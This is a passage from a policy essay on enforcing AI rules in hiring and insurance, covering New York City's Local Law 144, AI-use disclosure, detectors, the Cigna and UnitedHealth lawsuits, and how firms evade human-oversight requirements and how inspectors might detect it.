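Inspectors can identify only the first breach from records. The second duty is just as clear, but inspectors can't see the fact that triggers it. The third depends on how much the AI contributed to a decision, and the fourth depends on a person's state of mind.

### New York City's trigger

The third duty roughly matches New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants who live in the city. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts as a separate violation.

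The law covers a tool only if the employer uses its output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under a rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, a score counts as doing this if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by a person.

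A criterion's weight on paper can differ greatly from its actual influence. Suppose an employer's formula gives the software's score 30 per cent of the total, an interview 40 per cent and experience 30 per cent. The score isn't the heaviest criterion, so the law doesn't apply. But if interviewers give nearly everybody between 70 and 75 out of 100 while the software's scores run from 20 to 90, the interview can move an applicant by 2 points and the software by 21. For a junior post where nobody has much experience, the software largely decides the ranking. An inspector would need the formula and all the applicants' marks to discover this, and many managers don't use a formula.

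Two employers that rent the same software can also have different duties, depending on how they describe their procedures. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* (2024), a post on the law firm Fisher Phillips' blog, explained that employers are not covered as long as human managers play the predominant role. State legislators had proposed bills to cover any tool that assists a decision.

### What a missing audit proves

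Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check 391 employers for audit reports and notices, searching as a job seeker would. About five months after enforcement began, 18 employers (5 per cent) had posted an audit report and 13 (3 per cent) had posted a notice.

According to the study, the 95 per cent of employers without a visible audit were not necessarily all breaking the law. An employer may not use such software, may have judged that its software isn't covered, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit and withheld it, or posted it where nobody would look. A missing notice may have gone out by email. Some of these cases are breaches and some are lawful, but they look identical from outside, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Researchers who count the employers that complied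 therefore still can't tell how many of the others broke the law.

Another innocent explanation is that some employers stopped using the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 conference paper, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so they spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports. Employers and auditors often erased an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved it properly, and they had to drop it from their data.

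Researchers found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although more than 98 per cent of them use software to track job applications. This gap doesn't show how many companies broke the rule, because such software may only store CVs.

For each group, the auditor divides the software's selection rate by that of the most often selected group. Under an old rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies if it publishes the figure. In the published reports that Wright's team collected, 96 per cent of the ratios exceeded 0.8. But employers with bad results had good reason not to publish them, since an audit can supply evidence for a discrimination claim.

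Missing data can also hide a low ratio, as Gerchick and colleagues show. In the worked example in New York City's rule, the software selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84. The audit leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If just 22 of them were Black applicants whom the software rejected, and the white selection rate stayed the same, the ratio would fall below 0.8. A reader of the published summary can see that 250 people were left out, but not how many of them were rejected Black applicants.

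### One violation or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

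We can learn little about the vague trigger from this gap, because the 32 companies had in effect accepted that the law covered them. The department took them from lists of employers that had already published audits, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. The department missed them mostly because it didn't look carefully. It had an "Enforcement Workbook" that it did not use, and it did not consult the city's technology office.

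When the auditors made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in the whole period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026).

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to study why complaints were so rare. Those refusals matter more than most of what it accepted, because applicants cannot see when the law is broken.

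### Enforcement in 2026

Since then, the department has received more money from the mayor and a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In May he told the City Council that the department had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, its highest number ever (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). His testimony lists many cases against delivery apps, self-storage companies, solar companies and fast-food franchises, but does not mention Local Law 144. None of the new cases that Gibson Dunn described in April, in *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), was brought under the hiring law either.

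More enforcement may follow. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). In November *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), on the law firm WilmerHale's blog, listed algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with its own complaint portal and the power to recommend penalties but not impose them.

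### Vague trigger, weak staffing or small fines

All three may have contributed to the law's poor record, and the evidence allows a rough separation.

Weak staffing is the explanation with the most direct support. Even when the trigger was not an issue, the department found one problem where auditors found 17. Its previous commissioner told the council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

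Staffing in general cannot be the whole explanation, because the same department enforces other laws vigorously. Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, told the council in March that the department had carried out more than 52,000 inspections and 1,230 investigations in a year. In 2025 it won $38.9 million from Starbucks under the Fair Workweek Law, which requires retail and fast food employers to announce schedules in advance, pay extra for certain changes and keep records. An inspector can compare a posted schedule with a payslip. Workers also know when their shifts change, whereas rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them. The comparison is imperfect because the scheduling law is older, the workers it covers are easier to organise, and the department knows the subject better.

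Wright and colleagues calculate that the fines, though each looks small, could reach a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year for using an unaudited tool every day. But if the chance of being caught in a given year is one in a thousand, the expected cost is about $550, almost certainly less than the cost of an audit. Larger fines would raise the expected cost only in proportion to the chance of detection.

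The vague trigger explains why that chance is so low for employers that publish nothing. More inspectors could partly make up for the vagueness. If it took ten hours to obtain one employer's records and decide whether the law applied, checking all 391 employers in the study would occupy about two people for a year. Kaplow's comparison would predict this extra work, because a standard has to be applied case by case. A department with 409 staff could probably spare two people. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows the department to investigate on its own initiative, though Wright and colleagues thought it did not.

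But inspectors would need records to check. Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to record how much weight a score received, so an employer can answer an inspector with a description written after the fact. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) also reports that the department did not consistently consult the technology office when deciding whether the law covered a tool. Connecticut will face a similar problem from October 2027, when its law begins to apply to software whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. Colorado's proposed presumption would at least require the company, which holds the records, to show that the software did not influence the decision.

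### A plain duty that outsiders cannot check

Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell employees when they use AI in covered decisions, however little the AI contributes, though the state has postponed its detailed rules. Academic journals have more experience with this kind of duty, because most of them now ask authors to disclose AI use. The disclosure appears in the paper, so anyone can see whether it is there.

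*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-Assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers. About 70 per cent of the journals had adopted a policy on AI, usually one that required disclosure. Signs of AI writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. A full-text search of 164,000 papers found that, of the roughly 75,000 published since 2023, 76 disclosed AI use.

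That is one paper in a thousand, but the relevant figure is the share of AI-assisted papers that disclosed the use of AI. Kobak and colleagues (2025) estimated from the sudden spread of words that chatbots use often, such as "delves", that at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts in 2024 had been processed with a language model. If the same share held for the 75,000 papers, about 10,000 of them used AI and fewer than 1 per cent of those disclosed it. This estimate is rough because the fields and years differ, some journals do not require authors to disclose help with grammar, and a search of published text misses disclosures made only to the editor.

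The American Association for Cancer Research could compare its authors' declarations with a detector's output. *Nature* reported in September 2025 that the association had found AI-written text in 23 per cent of abstracts submitted in 2024, and that fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use although its journals required it. Disclosure is far more common in mathematics. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that about half of new papers in the field disclose AI contributions. Perhaps a plain duty works better where colleagues expect people to follow it. Elsewhere, an author who says nothing runs almost no risk, because an editor who finds no disclosure cannot tell whether the author used AI.

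### What a detector can add

Inspectors could use detection software to tell whether AI wrote a text if the software were reliable enough to justify an accusation, but the first tools were not. OpenAI's detector caught 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text, and the company withdrew it in July 2023. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language test. On average, the detectors classified 61 per cent of the essays as AI-written.

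Newer AI-text detectors are far more accurate. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and found that the best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or AI writing for human writing, even in short passages.

Suppose a journal receives 10,000 papers, 1,500 of which contain AI-written text. With OpenAI's old detector, an editor would flag 390 of those and also 765 papers that people wrote unaided, so about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. A detector that catches 95 per cent of the papers with AI text and wrongly flags one in 200 human-written papers would produce 1,425 correct flags and about 43 false ones. That is accurate enough for deciding which authors to question, but too many innocent authors would be flagged to punish anyone without questioning them first.

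A text detector checks only whether a machine produced the words. It would miss a researcher who had a model design the statistical analysis and then wrote it up herself. It would also flag a researcher who did all the research and had a model smooth her English, even at a journal that permits this without disclosure. Text detection is no use for Local Law 144, because the disputed fact is what a manager did with a score.

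### Montana's speed limit

Road law offers a better comparison, since lawmakers have governed the same conduct with a functional test and with a number.

In December 1995, after Congress abolished the national speed limit, Montana went back to its old daytime rule for cars, which most people knew as "reasonable and prudent". It required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper", considering traffic, brakes, the vehicle's weight, the view ahead, and the road's width, slope and surface. In March 1996 a patrol officer stopped Rudy Stanko, who was driving at 85 miles an hour on a rural highway. The officer thought this was too fast for that road but gave no opinion on what speed would have been legal.

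The Montana Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *State v. Stanko* in December 1998, holding that the rule was too vague to satisfy the state constitution's guarantee of due process. A driver could not know the limit in advance, and each officer could set his own. The inspecting officer knew the speed, the road and the weather, and nobody disputed them. The law failed because those facts did not settle whether the driver had broken it.

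The legislature set a 75 mph limit on the interstates, starting the following May. Its effect on safety is hard to see in the statewide death totals, which include many roads and crashes that the change did not affect. According to federal records, 200 people died on Montana's roads in 1996, 265 in 1997 and 237 in 1998, an average of 234. In 2000, the first full year with the limit, 237 people died. Deaths varied far more between years under the old rule than between the old rule and the new one. The totals are therefore poor evidence about harm, though Montana's experience is still good evidence about whether a rule can be enforced.

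"Materially influence" and "substantially assist" are open to the same vagueness objection as Montana's "reasonable and proper" speed rule, and xAI raised that objection against Colorado's first AI law. But Montana punished an individual driver for a split-second judgment, while an employer has lawyers and months to plan, so courts may well tolerate more vagueness in rules for employers.

### Drink-driving

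Before October 1967, British prosecutors had to prove that drink had impaired a person's ability to drive. They relied on a police officer's account of slurred speech or a doctor's account of an unsteady walk, and defendants disputed this evidence. The Road Safety Act 1967 added a second offence, driving with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood, and let the police use a roadside breath test. The older offence remained, so the police could still charge a driver who was below the limit but plainly unfit to drive.

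Ross (1973) found in *Law, Science, and Accidents* that deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights, when people drink most, fell by about two-thirds at first. The effect faded over the next few years. Ross thought publicity had made drivers overestimate their chance of being tested, and experience corrected them. The fall cannot be credited to the fixed limit alone, because the breath test and the publicity were introduced at the same time.

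Evidence from American states is cleaner but concerns a smaller change. Dee (2001), in *Does Setting Limits Save Lives?*, compared states that lowered their blood-alcohol limit from 0.10 to 0.08 per cent with those that had not yet done so, and estimated that the lower limit cut traffic deaths by about 7 per cent. Because these states already had a numerical limit, the estimate is little guide to the effect of replacing a judgment with a number.

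The blood-alcohol limit worked because of two features that most rules on AI lack. An officer can take the reading in a minute without relying on the driver's records or honesty, and crash risk rises with the reading. Blomberg and colleagues (2009) estimated that a driver at 0.08 is about 2.7 times as likely to crash as a sober one, and a driver at 0.15 about 22 times as likely.

Nobody has shown that the AI's share of a decision is related to harm in this way. A score that accounts for 80 per cent of a decision may be fairer than the manager who accounts for the rest. Cannabis may be the closer parallel. Laboratories can measure THC, its active ingredient, in a driver's blood, and several states have set limits. But the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety concluded in 2016 that the science did not support any particular threshold, because blood levels correspond so poorly to impairment. A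 limit of "no more than 40 per cent AI" would have the same defect even if inspectors could measure the AI's share.

The British arrangement applies to AI better than the British number does. A legislature can pair a plain duty with a functional test, so that inspectors can prove a breach of the duty in ordinary cases and still use the test to pursue unusual ones. For AI, the plain duty would probably have to be a duty to keep records.

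### Records that let an inspector judge a review

Rules on human oversight are the hardest to check because they depend on what the overseer understood. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses this problem for the EU's AI Act. Article 14 of the Act says that the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override the system when necessary.

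An auditor could turn this into a checklist. One of the paper's sample items is that the overseer "has been made aware" of the tendency to trust AI too much. Article 14 is about staying aware, which is a state of mind. The checklist item is easy to check because an auditor only has to find an entry in a training log, but this also means an organisation can pass with overseers who notice nothing.

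The alternative is to test whether overseers catch errors by watching them work with the system. That takes time and people who know how to run experiments, and the results may not transfer to another workplace or hold after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by running an experiment when the checklist leaves doubt. Theirs is a position paper, and nobody has yet shown that the combination works. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that its own was the best possible. Records made at the time of the decision are the obvious remedy, and some cost very little.

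A time log is the simplest evidence, and it can prove a breach but not compliance. Suppose a hiring manager has to consider each application the software recommends rejecting. A 1,000-word application takes four minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so if the log shows that she closed 300 of them after nine seconds each, she did not read them. But a file that stayed open for ten minutes doesn't prove that she read it, because she may have been doing something else.

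An inspector can interpret an override rate, the share of recommendations that a reviewer rejects, only by comparing it with the software's error rate. If the software is wrong in 5 cases out of 100 and a careful manager would notice three of those errors, the chance that she overrides nothing in 200 cases is about 0.2 per cent. A record of 200 cases without an override would therefore be strong evidence that a manager was not reviewing carefully. Over 20 cases the chance is 54 per cent, so a record without an override would be weak evidence. The inspector also needs to know how the error rate was measured, because an employer that has never measured it cannot say how many overrides to expect.

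Planted errors solve that problem, because the employer knows exactly which recommendations are wrong. Airport security has long used software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener reacts. An employer could mark some strong applications "reject", see whether the manager objects, and correct them before any letter goes out. If she catches 30 of 50, her true catch rate is probably between 46 and 74 per cent. If she catches 6 of 10, it could be from about 30 to 90 per cent, so a small firm would need a long time to get a useful estimate.

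A legislature could replace "considers each application properly" with a minimum catch rate for planted errors, which an inspector can look up. Somebody would have to choose the rate, and the test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. A manager who spots every misread diploma may still miss that the software marks down applicants with career gaps.

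## How each kind of rule is evaded

Evasion here means following a rule's wording in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a manager who knows that the inspector reads time logs can leave files open over lunch to lengthen the logged time. Evasion is profitable when the saving exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, and the penalty is zero if the wording permits the trick. If a firm saves $100,000 and inspectors catch such firms 2 per cent of the time, the penalty has to exceed $5 million to make evasion unprofitable.

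### A doctor who signs without reading

A firm can evade a bright-line rule such as "only a physician may refuse" by having a physician rubber-stamp whatever the software proposes. This works because a signature counts as proof of compliance.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a system at the American health insurer Cigna. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify each test. When a bill pairs a test with a diagnosis that isn't on the list, the system marks the claim for refusal, and a Cigna doctor signs the refusals in batches. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000, or about 3,000 per working day.

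At ten minutes each, refusing 100,000 claims would take eight doctors about a year (16,700 hours). At 1.2 seconds each, it would take one doctor about 33 hours, less than a working week.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Until then it had paid every claim for the test without review. It estimated that the change would lead it to refuse 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and then a doctor look at the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars. At $200 each, ordinary refusals would have cost about $3.6 million, so adding the test made financial sense only if nobody read the files.

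Appeals did little to change the calculation, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. It refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician, who appealed. He won after seven months, when an outside reviewer found the test justified, and Cigna paid the bill. If an insurer wrongly refused a hundred such bills, and 5 per cent of the patients appealed and won, it would pay $1,750 of the $35,000 it owed. Each lost appeal would have to cost it about 20 times the bill before the refusals lost money.

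Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings. It added that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit, Cigna says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before signing. A doctor can quickly check two codes against a list, but that only repeats the software's comparison and adds nothing from the patient's record.

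Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors operated PxDx. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the argument in March 2025 in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). In the judge's view, the wording of the plan rules out a process in which an algorithm makes the decision and the medical director only "pushes the button". The judge applied the same reasoning to a California statute that allows only licensed professionals to refuse care as unnecessary.

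The ruling took the patients' allegations as true, as courts do at that stage, so it settles what the words mean but not what Cigna's doctors did. The judge also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, and three of the six patients lost their other claims because Cigna showed they had never received a PxDx letter. By August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The two sides proposed that the patients ask the court in late October to let them represent everyone affected, and an existing order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

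A daily limit on how many refusals one reviewer may sign would be a cheaper countermeasure than a lawsuit. At ten minutes each, the limit for an eight-hour day is 48. An inspector only has to count signatures, and a reviewer gains nothing by leaving fifty files open at once. The insurer would have to pay for the 16,700 hours of review, and one that would not do so would go back to approving cheap tests, including some that patients don't need. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed PxDx, made roughly this objection when he said that reviewing every refusal by hand would add administrative expense to medicine. His objection is reasonable where the list is right, although an insurer that relies on the list could say so in its letters, without a doctor's signature.

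### Moving the software one step earlier

A rule that reserves the last step for a person leaves the earlier steps open to software. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) makes this point about EU law on online platforms, where requiring human review implies that companies may automate everything before it. Even a conscientious reviewer may see only what the software has left for her to decide. This defeats bright-line rules and weakens functional tests that examine only the final decision.

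The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict concerns such an earlier step. The program predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need by comparing her with about six million others, and a doctor is then supposed to decide when payment stops. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026), by Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, describes what allegedly happened between the prediction and the decision. Internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

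One per cent of a 20-day prediction is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff who gave one patient two extra days had to take two days from others. Either way, the prediction would have shaped the file long before a doctor saw it.

UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage, calling the claim a "faulty premise". In March 2026 a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left that question for later but ordered the company to produce evidence that bears on it (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, 2026). The company must hand over documents on whether its designers meant the program to replace physicians' decisions, and on how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. It may withhold the source code and the underlying data. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling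 Order* (2026), the families' motion to represent all affected patients is due on 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

UnitedHealth's rising refusal rate, which critics often cite as evidence, suggests that the insurer wanted to pay for less care after hospital stays, but it is weak evidence of which tool the insurer used. Healthcare Dive reports from a Senate investigation that the company refused 8.7 per cent of requests for such care in 2019 and 22.7 per cent in 2022, while its refusal rate for skilled nursing homes rose ninefold. The rise coincided with the adoption of nH Predict. But these are requests to begin care, and the families complain that the insurer cut care short. The overall rate also includes rehabilitation hospitals, where the company has sworn that it doesn't use the program.

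Other insurers have moved software to an earlier stage, where nobody refuses anything. PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) reports that Sun Life uses an outside company's AI to find members with cancer and other costly conditions and connect them to clinical trials "before high-cost claims escalate". Sun Life puts the average cost of cancer at $252,000 per patient a year. Aetna's Care Paths tool recommends health programs to members according to their conditions. Many patients will benefit from such suggestions, and the companies may not have designed them to avoid a law. But a patient who accepts a cheaper course of treatment receives no refusal, so the state laws that reserve refusals for clinicians don't apply.

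Lawmakers can widen a rule's trigger to cover earlier outputs, much as the EU Court of Justice did when it treated SCHUFA's credit score as a decision. For insurers, the wider trigger would also burden a program that reminds diabetics to have their eyes tested. A narrower measure would ban staff targets tied to a program's prediction. Insurers have to communicate a target to staff, so an inspector has a good chance of finding it in writing. Under the ban, insurers would lose a way to notice employees who approve needlessly long stays, though they could still compare patients' recoveries.

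### Splitting the task

People can evade a rule that applies only above a certain size by splitting one large thing into several small ones. Numerical rules are the easiest to evade this way. American banks, for example, must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. In 1988 a gambler named Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 and wanted to avoid such a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee, and he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each.

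Congress had made this a crime two years earlier. But in 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved he knew that splitting the payments was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within months.

An employer could do something similar under New York City's Local Law 144, which applies when a score outweighs every other criterion. Suppose the employer buys three scores from the same vendor, for skills, personality and a recorded video, and weights each at 20 per cent and the interview at 40 per cent. The software's scores make up 60 per cent of the result, but no single score outweighs the interview.

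Splitting a task to stay below a trigger can be countered by adding related parts together before applying the trigger, but it can be hard to decide which parts are related. This is easy for two scores from one vendor, and harder for a vendor's score and a spreadsheet that a manager wrote herself. Banking law also punishes people for splitting deposits to avoid reporting requirements, and this has caught many who had done nothing else wrong. The tax authorities seized money from small businesses that made frequent deposits under $10,000, and in 2017 a Treasury inspector general found that most of the sampled money came from lawful sources.

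### Stopping just below the number

A firm can also stay under a numerical limit without dividing anything. In France, many labour laws, including the duty to set up a works council, applied only to firms with at least 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. They found that the number of firms declined smoothly with size, except for an excess just below 50 employees and a shortfall just above. They estimated that the laws cost firms the same as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

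In a 2022 policy note, Askenazy and colleagues found much less bunching just below 50 employees in payroll data than in the headcounts that firms declare themselves. Some firms with 50 or more employees apparently reported 49. A threshold therefore gives firms a reason to change their behaviour or to report falsely, and false reporting is easier.

Inspectors can use the same method to detect evasion. Suppose a rule requires at least five minutes for each review, and a lender's log contains 10,000 reviews. Based on the rest of the log, an inspector would expect about 400 to last between 5 and 5½ minutes. If she finds 1,900, reviewers probably kept about 1,500 reviews open just to reach the minimum. She cannot tell which ones, so the pattern justifies a closer look but doesn't prove a breach in any single file.

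Lawmakers can reduce bunching just below a threshold by letting duties grow in steps, so that no single employee or minute matters much, but firms then have more rules to learn. In 2019 France instead changed many duties so that they apply only after a firm has stayed above the threshold for five years in a row. This made firms less afraid to grow past 50 employees, but their workers wait longer for protection.

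### Writing the file to fit the test

Legislators and agencies often publish the factors they will weigh in a functional test, and a firm can write its records to match. Under American overtime law, employers need not pay overtime to salaried staff above a certain pay level whose main duty is management. In *Too Many Managers*, Cohen, Gurun and Ozel (2023) found almost five times as many managerial titles in job advertisements around that pay level. One was "Director of First Impression", for a front-desk worker. Such a title does not satisfy the legal test, which concerns what the person does all day, but it makes the firm's records appear to comply, and the employee has to challenge them.

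A complete file may prove little about whether a person reviewed the case. One of Cigna's medical officers told the court that each PxDx letter listed the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy, all of which software could fill in. Language models make the problem worse. A loan officer who spends two minutes writing genuine reasons for each of 500 refusals needs almost 17 hours, while a model can write 500 different paragraphs, each mentioning the applicant's income and debts, within minutes. An inspector who looks for copied wording will find none. Colorado's draft ban on AI assistance in human review would forbid using a model this way, but only the officer's colleagues are likely to know that it happened.

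Better evidence comes from records produced during the work, such as a log of the documents the officer opened or a judgment she recorded before the software showed her its answer. An inspector can also choose 20 files and ask the officer to explain them. At half an hour each, that takes ten hours per lender, and an officer may honestly have forgotten a file from last spring.

### Vague rules, cautious firms and bold ones

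Vague rules are harder to evade in one respect, because firms can't stay just below a threshold that hasn't been specified. But the effect of vagueness on a firm depends on how likely the firm thinks it is to be caught. Suppose each minute of review costs a lender $2 and the penalty for an inadequate review is $100. One legislature requires five minutes of review. Another requires "adequate" review, and lenders expect a court to set the minimum between two and ten minutes, with every point in that range equally likely.

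| Chance that an inspector checks the file | Minutes under the five-minute rule | Minutes under "adequate review" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 5 | 10 |
| 15 per cent | 5 | 0 |

With a 30 per cent chance of inspection, skipping review costs the lender $30 on average, so under the vague rule it will spend $20 on a ten-minute review to be safe. At 15 per cent, skipping costs $15 on average. A ten-minute review costs more than that, and a shorter one reduces the risk too little to justify its cost, so the lender does nothing. The five-minute rule costs $10 to obey, so both lenders obey it. Below a 10 per cent chance of inspection, both rules fail.

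In experiments, people responded differently to unclear law and to uncertain enforcement. Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms*, argued that a vague norm leaves people room to read it in their own interest. Feldman and Teichman (2009) followed this up in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, giving several hundred students in Israel and the United States versions of one hypothetical situation. The expected penalty was always the same, but some versions had an unclear law and others had a clear law with patchy enforcement. Students were less inclined to comply when the law itself was unclear.

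Uncertainty about enforcement can even improve compliance. In a laboratory game modelled on speeding, DeAngelo and Charness (2012) found that players broke the rule less when they did not know which enforcement regime they faced. The evidence comes mostly from individuals playing for small stakes or answering questions, and a company with a legal department may be more calculating. Still, the results favour a clear duty with unpredictable inspections.

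Precise wording also helps people who mean to comply. Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018) had volunteers edit a document with either general or detailed instructions, and the detailed instructions produced better work. That fits the case of a reviewer who wants to do the job properly but doesn't know what it includes.

### What the countermeasures cost

Patients suing Cigna asked a court to look past form to substance. That remedy reaches tricks that no drafter foresaw, but it is slow. The case began only because journalists obtained internal documents, and more than four years will have passed between its filing and the trial. Similarly, American courts can ignore a transaction that has no purpose except to avoid tax, but taxpayers have spent decades arguing over which transactions those are.

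A presumption can achieve part of the same effect in advance. A legislature could presume that nobody reviewed a refusal if the person who signed it had signed more than 48 that day. The insurer could rebut this by showing, for example, that the extra refusals concerned duplicate bills. Honest firms would have to keep evidence they would otherwise throw away. A dishonest firm would hire enough reviewers to keep each one within the limit of 48 and tell them to approve every refusal.

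A minimum review time has the same weakness, since reviewers can let the time pass without reading. It is still worth having because it removes most of the saving from cursory review, so a firm that must pay a doctor for ten minutes has little reason to stop her from reading.

When inspectors rely on complaints, a firm can evade a rule by working out who is unlikely to complain. By December 2022 UnitedHealthcare had a working group on how machine learning could predict which cases patients were most likely to appeal and win, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. An insurer could use such predictions to approve deserving cases at the start, or to refuse patients who are unlikely to appeal. Random audits remove the advantage of refusing those patients, because inspectors are as likely to open their files as anyone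 else's.

Deterring insurers from skipping reviews would take a manageable amount of inspection. If an insurer skips the review in a tenth of its refusals, a random sample of 20 refusals will include at least one skipped review 88 per cent of the time. Suppose inspectors can recognise a skipped review and visit a fifth of insurers each year. The yearly chance of detection is then about 18 per cent, and a penalty of six times the saving is enough to deter. If the chance were one in a thousand, the penalty would have to be a thousand times the saving. Checking 20 files at each of 100 insurers over five years, at an hour per file, takes 2,000 hours, about one inspector's work for a year. The main expense is hiring clinicians who can tell a skipped review from a quick one.

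Duties on vendors would apply before any insurer uses the software. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, describes a proposal by the law professor Jennifer Oliva under which states would test coverage software before its sale and monitor it afterwards. This suits the problem of early steps because the state examines the prediction itself, wherever an insurer uses it. UnitedHealth and Humana both used nH Predict, so one examination would have covered both. Oliva also hopes that regulating a product would avoid the federal law that keeps states from regulating employers' own health plans, though she concedes that courts may not agree. She answers the objection that testing will discourage developers by saying it is "a regulatory success" if testing makes an unsound algorithm unprofitable.

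Testing the software does not stop a doctor from signing refusals without reading the claims. It may also miss software that an insurer writes for itself, as Cigna did. In its answer to the patients' lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx, a list that matches procedures with diagnoses, is an "algorithm". The list is simple enough to make that argument possible, so a legislature would do better to define the product by its use, as anything that selects claims for refusal.

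## Whether a required human step prevents errors

Suppose an insurer obeys its state's law honestly, and a clinician reads every file before she signs. She will correct some of the software's mistakes, but sometimes she will also overrule it when it was right. Whether patients gain depends on three probabilities. The software is right with probability p, the clinician corrects a wrong answer with probability r, and she spoils a right one with probability s. The final answer is right if the software was right and she left it alone, or if the software was wrong and she corrected it, so the final accuracy is:

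p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r

Her review adds (1 − p)r right answers and removes ps of them. It therefore helps only while p is below r/(r + s).

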